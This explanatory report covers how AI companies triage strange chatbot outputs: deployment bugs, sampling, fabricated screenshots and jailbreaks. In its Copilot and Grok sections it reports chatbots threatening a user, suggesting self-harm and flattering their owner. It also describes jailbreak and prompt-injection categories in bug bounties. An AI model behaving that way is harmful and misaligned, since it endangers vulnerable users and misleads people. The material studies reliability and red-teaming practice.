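# How AI companies triage strange model outputs reported by their users

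## What a company has in hand when a user reports a strange output

Users of AI chatbots and coding assistants regularly report strange outputs to the companies that run them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A user might report that a chatbot insulted someone, or that a coding assistant switched to Korean halfway through an English answer. Triage means sorting these reports by likely cause and urgency, and deciding which to investigate. The user may have provoked the output, the software that serves the model may have broken, or the model itself may be at fault. People disagree about which cause to suspect first, and some think outsiders should do part of the judging.

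Suppose a user sends a company a screenshot of one request and one reply. The user asked for help tidying up a cover letter, and the reply ends by calling the letter pathetic. The user says that nothing led up to the insult, and that may well be true. But the screenshot shows only the start and end of a long process, and it leaves out most of what could explain the insult.

### Between the question and the reply

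A language model receives the user's question as part of a longer text, put together by the harness, a program that also manages the model's memory, tools and settings. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a January 2026 account of the harness behind its coding assistant, describes how the program inserts the user's input into a larger set of instructions. According to a summary by ZenML, a software vendor, the finished prompt starts with a system message that OpenAI's server controls, followed by descriptions of the tools, the client program's own instructions, and then the conversation.

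The conversation includes earlier messages that the screenshot doesn't show. Ten messages earlier, the user may have asked the chatbot to play a cruel hiring manager. OpenAI notes in the same post that the prompt grows with the conversation, and that every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words and pieces of words) it can handle in one call. When a Codex session gets close to that limit, the harness has the model summarise the conversation, clears it, and starts again from the summary. Tibo (2025), writing for OpenAI's Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that performance drops as these summaries pile up within a session. So in a long chat, the model may be responding to a summary of what the user wrote, which a screenshot would not show.

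Some products also store notes from past chats and insert them into new ones. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists a command that switches this on or off, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT users temporary chats that don't create or update memories. If a user wrote "be brutal with me" in March, a product with memory might apply that request when the user asks for help with a cover letter in June, and the user might have forgotten writing it.

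The company also has the system prompt, the instructions it places before the user's text, which the user usually cannot see. Small changes to it can matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a line the company added to its coding assistant's system prompt to make the model less wordy, which capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. When engineers later removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and they took the line out. The same post describes a fault in the harness. Engineers had meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

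The company then sends the finished prompt to a server. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip and sells access through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes how the company's routing software sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server tended to return to it, and one person could get a run of poor answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

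The two remaining layers are the weights and sampling. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds. Everyone who uses the same version of a model gets the same weights, so a fault in them should turn up, at some rate, for anyone who sends the same prompt. It may not turn up every time because sampling can produce different responses to the same prompt.

### Why one prompt gives many replies

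At each step, the model produces a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete.

Before drawing each token, companies remove the least probable candidates. Anthropic describes a common method, top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability that Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose that after "your letter is" the model gives "clear" 70%, "good" 29.5% and "pathetic" 0.1%, with the remaining 0.4% spread thinly over all other tokens. With a cutoff of 0.99, "clear" and "good" already reach the total, so "pathetic" is excluded. With a cutoff of 0.999, "pathetic" stays in and is picked about once in a thousand draws. The model then computes every later token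 from a reply that contains an insult, so a single unlikely draw can make the rest of the reply worse.

The trimming of unlikely tokens can itself fail. In August 2025, a misconfiguration at Anthropic occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A separate fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, sometimes discarded the most probable one.

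The same prompt can produce different replies even when engineers switch off the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to place Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

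The replies differed because the server was also handling other users' requests. It processes many requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size didn't affect it, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of their fix.

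Reproducing a reported output means making it occur again under known conditions, and one failed attempt is very weak evidence against the report. Suppose an investigator pastes the cover-letter prompt into the chatbot and gets a polite reply. The probability of that result is 99.9% if the insult really does appear once in a thousand replies and 100% if the user faked the screenshot, so it hardly helps the investigator decide between the two. In general, if the output appears at rate *p*, the probability that *n* independent reruns all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in a thousand, a hundred reruns will all come out clean about 90% of the time, and it takes roughly 3,000 to bring that probability below 5%.

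Even that assumes the investigator has recreated the right conditions. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run just before it and whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the 2026 harness bug hard for staff to trigger.

### Naming the cause

The usual names for what went wrong differ by where in this process the cause lies.

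| Cause | Where it lies | In the cover-letter case |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated report | Outside the system, which never produced the output | The user edited the screenshot |
| User manipulation | In text that the user wrote in order to draw the output out | Above the frame sits a prompt written to defeat the model's rules |
| Deployment bug | In the software, settings or hardware that serve the model; the weights are unchanged | A sampling fault lets a wildly improbable word through |
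| Model failure | In the weights, because of what the model learned in training | The model gives insults too high a probability |

Misalignment is a narrower term for a model failure in which the model acts against its developer's intentions or stated rules. An unprovoked insult would normally count, but a wrong date in the cover letter would more likely be a lack of ability.

Some cases don't fit these labels well. The user who asked for brutality in March and forgot about it caused the insult without manipulating anything, and nothing in the software broke. Deliberate settings are also hard to classify. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to cut delays, users complained that it felt less intelligent, and the company later called the change the wrong tradeoff. The settings were at fault and the weights had not changed, so "deployment bug" is the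 nearest label, even though the software did what its engineers wanted. Bad luck in sampling is not a separate cause. If a working sampler draws "pathetic" once in a thousand times, the weights and the prompt together produced that probability, and the investigator still has to ask why.

### What each channel delivers

How much of this an investigator can check depends on how the user sent the report. An emailed screenshot is close to the worst case because it includes no earlier messages, system prompt or record of the server, and anyone can edit an image.

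A thumbs-down on the same reply gives the company far more. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* tells consumers that the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, along with custom styles and preferences, but not raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. Anthropic also detaches the feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with the user's other chats. This protects privacy but would make a forgotten instruction from March hard to find. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says its button also covers the whole conversation, even for people who have opted out of training. Under Google's *Feedback policies* for AI Studio, its site for trying out models, the company also records which model answered, the parameters used, and some system metadata.

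Feedback commands in coding tools can give a company the most detail about a reported output. After complaints about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI rebuilt its command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation through the company's systems to the exact hardware that ran it. Tibo wrote that, with better tools and more help from users, the team began triaging more than 100 issues a day. In Claude Code, the feedback command sends the full conversation history, including code, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. The pop-up survey in the same product records only a rating, unless the user agrees to a second request to upload the session.

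Google Cloud's *Report issues and request features* says staff will review every new issue and tell the reporter once they have replicated and forwarded the problem. In the undated thread *Are bug reports welcome or are users just sent away?* on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes trying six times to report a bug through the help chat. Each attempt ended with the same unrelated links and a closed conversation. One person's experience can't show how OpenAI handles most reports.

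Public posts range from useless to excellent. The opening post of *GPT-5.4 in Codex Feels Degraded*, on the same forum, calls the model "dumb as a rock" but includes no transcript, and people replying asked for examples. Fitch, an outside developer, reported a Codex fault in January 2026 with its root cause, steps to reproduce it and benchmarks, and the fix went in the next day. Anthropic said that people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples made its 2026 fixes possible.

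Bug bounties pay for reports and have the strictest requirements. OpenAI opened a safety bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). For attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent, it requires the behaviour to recur at least 50% of the time. It explicitly excludes tricking a model into rude language. The cover-letter user's report would probably not qualify, whatever caused the output.

### Who looks, and what they can see

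At a developer, meaning a company that trains its own models, several groups may pick up a report. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams sort bounty submissions and can pass them to each other. OpenAI also tells users that its Model Quality team may review content they report. For the Codex complaints, OpenAI assembled a squad that spent a working week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. The company then set up a permanent team. A developer's staff can in principle examine every layer from the system prompt to the weights, though privacy rules limit which conversations they may open.

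Many chatbots are run by deploying businesses, such as a recruitment site that rents a model from a developer and puts its own name on the product. The site's staff can read their own system prompt, harness code, stored memory and any logs they keep. With a log of the conversation, they could quickly determine whether a user's screenshot is genuine. They can adjust some sampling settings, but they cannot inspect the routing, the sampling code or the weights.

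The developer can inspect those things but often doesn't hear about the insult. Google Cloud's *Safety best practices* advises businesses that build on its models to collect user feedback and monitor content themselves. Businesses using OpenAI's programming interface can't share feedback from its testing page until an account owner enables it. Claude Code's feedback reports are also off by default for customers who reach Claude through Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft's Foundry. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* notes that even on consumer-style plans for companies, an owner can disable the thumbs buttons for everyone in the organisation.

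When a company uses a model through a cloud provider, it has one more place to look for the cause. At its peak, the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Bedrock, and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A recruitment site that did not know which service had handled the request could greatly misjudge the likelihood of a routing fault.

Companies publish very little about how they handle reports of strange outputs. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, found no common method for handling model flaws that users report. It described the processes of most makers of free models as obscured and possibly inadequate, where a process existed at all. The large developers have since released a few detailed accounts, but Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it does not typically share such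 detail. The two Anthropic postmortems and OpenAI's Codex investigation all concern complaints numerous enough to force an inquiry, and none of them breaks the reports down by cause. There would be no public record of a single report of an insulting output that an engineer attributed to a prankster and quickly closed.

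## The case for suspecting the user first

An engineer who opens the cover-letter report could reasonably start by asking what the user did. Many people enjoy getting chatbots to misbehave, and they can easily produce more shocking outputs than all other users combined. Suppose a chatbot has a million ordinary conversations a week and insults the user in one of every 100,000, or 10 unprovoked insults in total. Suppose also that 1,000 people each try 20 times that week to get an insult and succeed one time in ten. They would get 2,000 insults, about 99.5% of the week's total. These numbers are only illustrative, but with a tenth as many people trying, the share would still be 95%.

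The worst of these are then the most likely to be shared, because people pass on whatever shocks or amuses them most, and a strange question usually gets an even stranger answer. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* described how more screenshots of replies from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, circulated as the prompts became more outlandish. Some screenshots may also be fake. Most web browsers let a person edit the text on a page before capturing it, and the result looks just like a genuine reply.

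Checking a report takes much longer than making one up. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reviews the first year in which Google paid outsiders for reporting flaws in its generative AI products. Staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even when the report was well written and included a clear video. Brown and Jaycox explained that when the problem doesn't appear in a rerun, staff can't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is in error, or the behaviour turns up about once in a hundred tries.

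AI has made the imbalance worse, at least for reports of security holes. In October 2026 Google stopped taking submissions to its bounty programme for open-source software, because automated reports had risen sharply and the vast majority were not valid. Arntz (2026), in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*, pointed out that filing a plausible report has become much easier, while checking it still takes a lot of human work. The software project curl had already ended its bounty earlier that year for much the same reason. Apple capped the number of open reports in its own programme, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. People who complain about a rude chatbot mostly aren't hoping for a payment, so their reports may well be more honest than these, but the company still has to pay someone to read them.

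The argument for suspecting the user is mainly about what to check first. Even someone who believed that most users were innocent might start with the user's part, because that check is the quickest to finish. With the whole conversation on screen, an engineer can often spot an edited screenshot, a request for role-play, or a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat the model's rules) within a minute or two. Ruling out a deployment bug can take far longer, and OpenAI's squad spent a working week on the Codex complaints.

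The argument for suspecting the user is much stronger for a viral post than for a private complaint. Somebody who presses thumbs-down on a reply has no audience and gains nothing by inventing a problem. An engineer who has learned from social media to expect pranksters could badly misjudge reports sent through the feedback button.

### Google and the AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google gave everyone in the United States AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes for the top of the search results page. Within about two weeks, people were sharing absurd and sometimes dangerous examples, and Google had a large number of viral posts to sort. Liz Reid, the new head of Google Search, wrote the company's explanation, according to Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews*.

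Google said that a "very large number" of the screenshots were fake. Some were obviously silly. Others seemed to show dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, or depression, but Google said those Overviews had never appeared. The company had also seen many nonsensical new searches, "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". It accepted that some of the odd and inaccurate Overviews were real, and explained how they came about.

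The model behind AI Overviews works with Google's ranking systems, and Google designed it to show only information that top web results support. Google says this generally stops the model from making things up, but it also means that a bad page can lead to a bad answer. Google's main example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" There was very little serious material online about this, a situation search engineers call a data void. But a geological software company had republished a satirical piece about it on its website. When someone typed the question into Google, the Overview repeated the joke and linked to the page.

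Discussion forums caused similar trouble. They often have good first-hand advice, but people also make jokes on them, and in one case the system suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In a small number of other cases, the system misread the language on a web page and gave inaccurate information.

Google then made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an Overview, limited the use of satire and humour, and cut back on forum posts and other user-written material where they could mislead. It also stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of query where they hadn't helped much, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions.

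Google's response to strange answers from AI Overviews is probably the best public example of a company suspecting users and still finding its own mistakes. Practically no one had searched "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, so the first person to ask was quite possibly trying to get a silly answer. Google fixed the problem anyway. If it had stopped investigating once it noticed that the question was strange, it might never have looked at how the system handled satire. Another reported question, about how to keep cheese from sliding off pizza, is one that users have an ordinary reason to ask.

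Outsiders can't check how Google sorted the posts. Google should have records of what it displayed, so its denial of the dangerous examples deserves some weight. But it didn't publish those records or say how many posts were in each group. It did report that Overviews violated its content policies on fewer than one in seven million of the queries where they appeared. Google encouraged people who came across the fakes to run the search themselves, but that was a poor test by then. It had switched the feature off for some queries, so a missing Overview didn't prove that a post was fake.

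### Copilot and the emojis

Microsoft had blamed users more fully three months earlier, after people posted disturbing replies from its chatbot, Copilot. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described several of them. Copilot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether they lived or died. It accused another user of lying and told them not to contact it again. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, published an exchange in which Copilot gave mixed messages about suicide.

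After investigating, Microsoft said that the behaviour was limited to a small number of prompts that people had intentionally crafted to bypass its safety systems. The company said it had strengthened its filters to block such prompts, and that people who used the service as intended would not experience the behaviour. Fraser denied trying to bypass the safety systems, and told Davalos and Bass that "there wasn't anything particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he had done.

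Fraser published the whole conversation so other people could judge for themselves. Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* describes it. Fraser began by asking Copilot not to use emojis, because they gave him panic attacks. Copilot promised not to and then used them in all six replies, one of which mocked him for the phobia. When he asked whether he should "just end it all", Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for and then suggested that perhaps he didn't. It also implied that it often lied, and listed ways it could oppose him, such as hacking into his devices.

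Some of Fraser's own messages were odd too. In one, he asked more than two dozen questions at once on a range of topics. In another, he wrote as if Copilot had already said it considered itself the Joker, the Batman villain, though he hadn't asked about the character before. Gizmodo's reporter thought he did appear to be trying to confuse the chatbot at one point.

Fraser was probably testing Copilot rather than asking it for help, and his message about the Joker could explain why Copilot took on that role. But asking a chatbot to leave out emojis is not an attempt to get around a safety rule, and Copilot failed at this simple request in its first reply, before Fraser had sent anything stranger. The exchange therefore supports a weaker claim than Microsoft's: Fraser's pushing made some of Copilot's replies worse, after it had already gone wrong without much pushing.

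A reporter's informal test supports the same conclusion. In Digital Trends' *'Take this as a threat' — Copilot is getting unhinged again*, Jacob Roach described a prompt that was going around the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. The user tells Copilot that emojis trigger their PTSD and asks it to avoid them, much as Fraser did. Hundreds of people had commented on the post, many sharing disturbing replies they had received. Roach assumed the screenshots were fake, then tried the prompt and got similar replies, including one that told him to take it as a threat.

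Roach made 20 or more attempts, using a "Creative" mode in which Copilot tends to add a lot of emojis. Sometimes Copilot mistakenly put one at the end of its first paragraph, and each time the rest of the reply turned strange. When it left emojis out, nothing bad followed, and Copilot ended the conversation and prompted him to start a new topic. He also told it to avoid commas, or to answer only in exclamation points, and it did surprisingly well at both. In a version where he mentioned only "great distress", Copilot still used emojis, but its replies were apologetic instead of threatening.

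One unlikely token can disrupt the rest of a reply, and the emoji may have done so here. When an emoji directly follows a promise to avoid emojis, the most likely continuation may be an apology or text in the voice of someone who broke the promise on purpose. This explanation is a guess, and one reporter's 20 attempts can't establish it. They do show that at least some of the screenshots were plausible and that a person could get such replies without special skill.

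Roach nonetheless agreed with much of Microsoft's account. He called the emoji prompt a form of prompt engineering, said that he and many of the Reddit users were trying to break Copilot, and didn't think a normal user would run into these replies. He may be right that this would be rare, but a person who really had panic attacks might write much the same opening message as Fraser, and Microsoft's statement gave no evidence that nobody had. A filter that blocks the prompt would protect that person from the threats but wouldn't explain why a request about emojis led to them.

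### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025 Musk offered a similar explanation with much less evidence. Over a few days, Grok's public replies on X had begun to praise him extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that Grok had called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and said it would have picked him over the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me".

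He had some grounds for saying so. Salon (2025) reported that the questions soon became vulgar and increasingly ludicrous, and it's hard to believe the people asking them wanted a serious answer. Once users noticed that Grok would rank Musk first at almost anything, they had an obvious reason to look for the most embarrassing example. The most widely shared replies are therefore a bad guide to how Grok answered ordinary questions.

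But some of the questions were ordinary. One person asked Grok who the single greatest person in modern history was, and Grok named Musk, whom the question hadn't mentioned. Engadget's reporter noted that Musk didn't explain how such straightforward questions could count as adversarial. The change also seemed to coincide roughly with the Grok 4.1 update a few days earlier, which would have to be a coincidence if users' prompts were the whole explanation.

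Many language models are sycophantic, meaning that they tend to flatter and agree with people. *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone except Shohei Ohtani* (2025) pointed out that ordinary sycophancy should have benefited everyone, whereas Grok's flattery seemed to extend only to Musk. This could hint at specific instructions about him. The system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4 didn't mention Musk by name, though it did acknowledge that Grok tended to cite its creators' public remarks. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* went further and described Grok as seemingly reprogrammed.

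None of these reporters could prove what had happened. A hidden instruction, a side effect of training and a habit of quoting Musk's own posts would all fit what they saw. It would have helped to ask Grok the same questions with another famous person in Musk's place. If the wording of the questions were to blame, that person should win about as often as Musk did. xAI could have run this comparison or published the prompts that Musk had in mind. Instead, it appeared to delete many of the replies, as it had after Grok's antisemitic posts that July. When Engadget asked about the deletions, the company responded only with "Legacy Media Lies".

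### What bug bounties leave out

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also rule out some kinds of report in advance, by excluding most jailbreaks and most strange or offensive replies from their public bug bounty programmes. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* (October 2025), Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* (last revised in April 2026), OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026, and the policy Anthropic posted in May 2026.

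| Company | What the public bounty excludes | Where the company sends such reports |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues | The feedback function inside each product |
| Microsoft | Content-related issues, and prompt injections that affect only the person who wrote them | Its portal for security researchers, marked "AI derived harm"; flaws in OpenAI's models go to OpenAI |
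| OpenAI | Jailbreaks, and ways around its content policy that show no safety or abuse impact | A feedback form on model behaviour, under a 2024 version of its security rules |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | A dedicated email address, with enough detail for staff to replicate the issue |

A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The companies pay when such an attack hurts someone else. For example, Google rewards people who show how to alter a victim's account, and OpenAI rewards people who can reliably hijack another user's agent. Google's original AI rules (2023) excluded jailbreaks and false answers produced "in your own session". If the cover-letter chatbot insults only the person typing, it doesn't do the kind of damage these programmes were set up to find.

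Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for Google's exclusion of jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a problem. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fixing them all could be impossible. OpenAI similarly wrote in its 2024 security rules that problems with model safety "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

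These reasons not to pay don't depend on the user being at fault. The exclusions also cover hallucinations and alignment issues, which can happen to someone who did nothing unusual. Still, some of the wording implies that the user provoked the model. OpenAI's 2024 list of excluded issues included "Getting the model to say bad things to you", but had no separate entry for a model that says bad things to someone who never asked for them.

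A low success rate doesn't show that most reports are pranks, either. In the first year of Google's AI bounty, about one in six of more than 140 reports led a product team to make a fix. Brown and Jaycox said this was similar to the rate across all of Google's bounties, including those for ordinary software.

Google has a good practical reason for choosing the feedback button. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the button captures details, such as the user's context and the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. The drawback is that users may not get a reply. In its bounty policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but makes no such promise to people who write to its address for model issues.

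The companies changed a lot in 2025 and 2026 but kept these exclusions. At the end of 2024, Google's bounty team said that researchers consistently wanted jailbreaks included, that it was reconsidering the question, and that it planned grants for selected researchers to study them. When Google launched a separate AI programme in October 2025, it still excluded jailbreaks, on the grounds that a bounty wasn't the right format for content problems. Microsoft removed "model manipulation" from its table of Copilot rewards in September 2025. According to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic used to ask people to send jailbreaks to a general user-safety address. It now has a dedicated address for them.

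OpenAI widened its rules the most. Its 2026 safety bounty covers agents that take harmful actions, even without a conventional security hole. The company may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there is a specific fix. In November 2026 it also raised its security bounty rewards for software vulnerabilities, to as much as $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy for CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, so reports of them don't get a public record that way either.

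OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for one kind of jailbreak, in private programmes that people must apply to join. In 2026 OpenAI made its temporary bounty on biological risks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety tests. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic's participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the company's permission to publish a jailbreak even after it has fixed the problem. Staff time was a consideration here too. Anthropic said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it had kept an earlier round invite-only so that it could give people timely feedback.

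These private programmes pay people to provoke a model on purpose, because the companies want to know whether their defences hold.

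## The case for suspecting the deployment first

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quoted a reply that asked whether the user would like to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". Griffin's *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (2024) reported that the chatbot also slipped into Spanglish and worried some users by suggesting it was in the room with them. One user wondered online whether they had broken it, though they had been using it as usual.

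The affected users didn't know each other, many had asked everyday questions (one wanted to know if a dog could have Cheerios), and the trouble started for all of them at about the same time. This pointed to a fault on OpenAI's side, so an engineer would have learned very little by starting with what the users had done. Outsiders couldn't tell what the fault was. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Goes Temporarily 'Insane' With Unexpected Outputs, Spooking Users* quotes the guesses that the news site Ars Technica collected: a temperature set too high, a loss of earlier messages, a new version of the model, or a bug in the memory feature. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, declined to guess in *ChatGPT has gone berserk* and argued that these systems had never been stable.

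OpenAI announced an investigation at 6:40 p.m. US Eastern Time, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*. The log in OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) lists the problem as "identified" only seven minutes later, although staff had probably started looking before the announcement. ChatGPT was working normally by the next day.

The cause was an update that OpenAI had meant as an improvement. A language model handles tokens as numbers, and OpenAI (2024) explained that the bug was in the step where the model chooses those numbers. It chose slightly wrong ones, producing words that made no sense together. The fault was in the inference kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU), which gave incorrect results only in certain GPU configurations. Most of the outsiders' guesses were also about settings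 and software, but none identified this fault.

### Why engineers look for a recent change

People who run large online services would have suspected a recent change from the start. A model's weights stay the same until the company releases new ones, while the software that serves them changes often. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has emphasised in the past that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But the company also said, in an August 2025 notice copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), that it often makes changes to improve efficiency. If a chatbot works on Monday and produces gibberish for thousands of people on Tuesday, and nobody has released a new model in between, something other than the weights has changed.

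For ordinary software, Google's *Introduction* to its book on running large services similarly attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system. It recommends releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly, and rolling back, which means restoring the previous version of the software.

Suspecting the deployment first is appealing in large part because engineers can roll it back before they understand the fault. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied serious incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5% of all the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code, compared with 15.2% by rolling back. Writing and releasing a proper fix takes time, and the engineers on call wanted to restore the service first.

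Engineers had also found that machine-learning systems mostly fail in the same ways as other software. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the difficulty of running one system across many computers. A conference slide by McGlohon (2021) listed the usual causes as badly validated rollouts, trouble with load balancing (sharing out requests among servers), and unexpected interactions between systems.

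These figures describe outages and serious incidents, not single rude replies. Some deployment faults also occur without a recent change. Chen and colleagues found that faulty GPUs can process requests incorrectly and produce gibberish, and a review of recent releases won't reveal a worn-out chip.

### Anthropic's three bugs

The fault at OpenAI was obvious as soon as people saw the replies. Anthropic had a much harder case in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped and most of Claude's answers still looked fine.

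| Fault | Models and dates | Effect on replies | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Worse answers from servers set up for very long prompts | Corrected the routing, starting on 4 September |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious syntax errors in code | Rolled back the change |
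| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, from late August to 4 September; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes went missing | Rolled back the change, then replaced the method |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. Anthropic estimated that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

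Such a small share of requests could reach so many people because heavy users send a lot of requests. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer. At 16%, someone who sends two has about the same chance. These estimates are rough because the routing was sticky, so bad answers came in runs.

The stray Thai and Chinese characters in replies came from a faulty setting on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault involved an optimisation meant to speed up the service.

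The compiler bug had the longest history. Claude is too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits it across many, and the software has to compare token probabilities on different chips. The model calculates those probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which turns Anthropic's code into chip instructions, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers because TPUs handle those faster. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could then produce different results, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates.

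Anthropic noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed the mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in the approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

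Suppose Claude is writing a cover letter and has got as far as "Dear hiring". It gives "manager" a probability of 0.90, "team" 0.06, "committee" 0.03 and "goblin" 0.01, and the top-p cutoff is high enough to keep all four. Now the software loses "manager". The other three add up to 0.10, so the software divides each by 0.10 to make them add up to 1, which gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Claude will usually write "team", which is harmless, but it will write "goblin" once in ten tries instead of once in a hundred.

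If the top token has probability *p*, losing it multiplies all the other probabilities by 1/(1 − *p*). That is a factor of 10 when *p* is 0.90 and 100 when it is 0.99, but less than 2 when it is 0.40. The bug therefore distorted Claude's choices most where the next word had been most predictable, which is also where a wrong word is easiest to notice.

Rollback worked well against this bug, and Anthropic's engineers didn't need to prove that a change had done harm before undoing it. They rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user reports that fitted the same fault. They couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, but they rolled that model back too, as a precaution.

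But a rollback can also fix a fault on one model without showing engineers that other models have it. Anthropic's first public notice was about Opus 4.1, which had given worse answers for 56.5 hours from 25 August. The company blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the model, and said it had already reversed the change for Opus 4.1. That period matches the dates of the output corruption, which continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. If this was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 about five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

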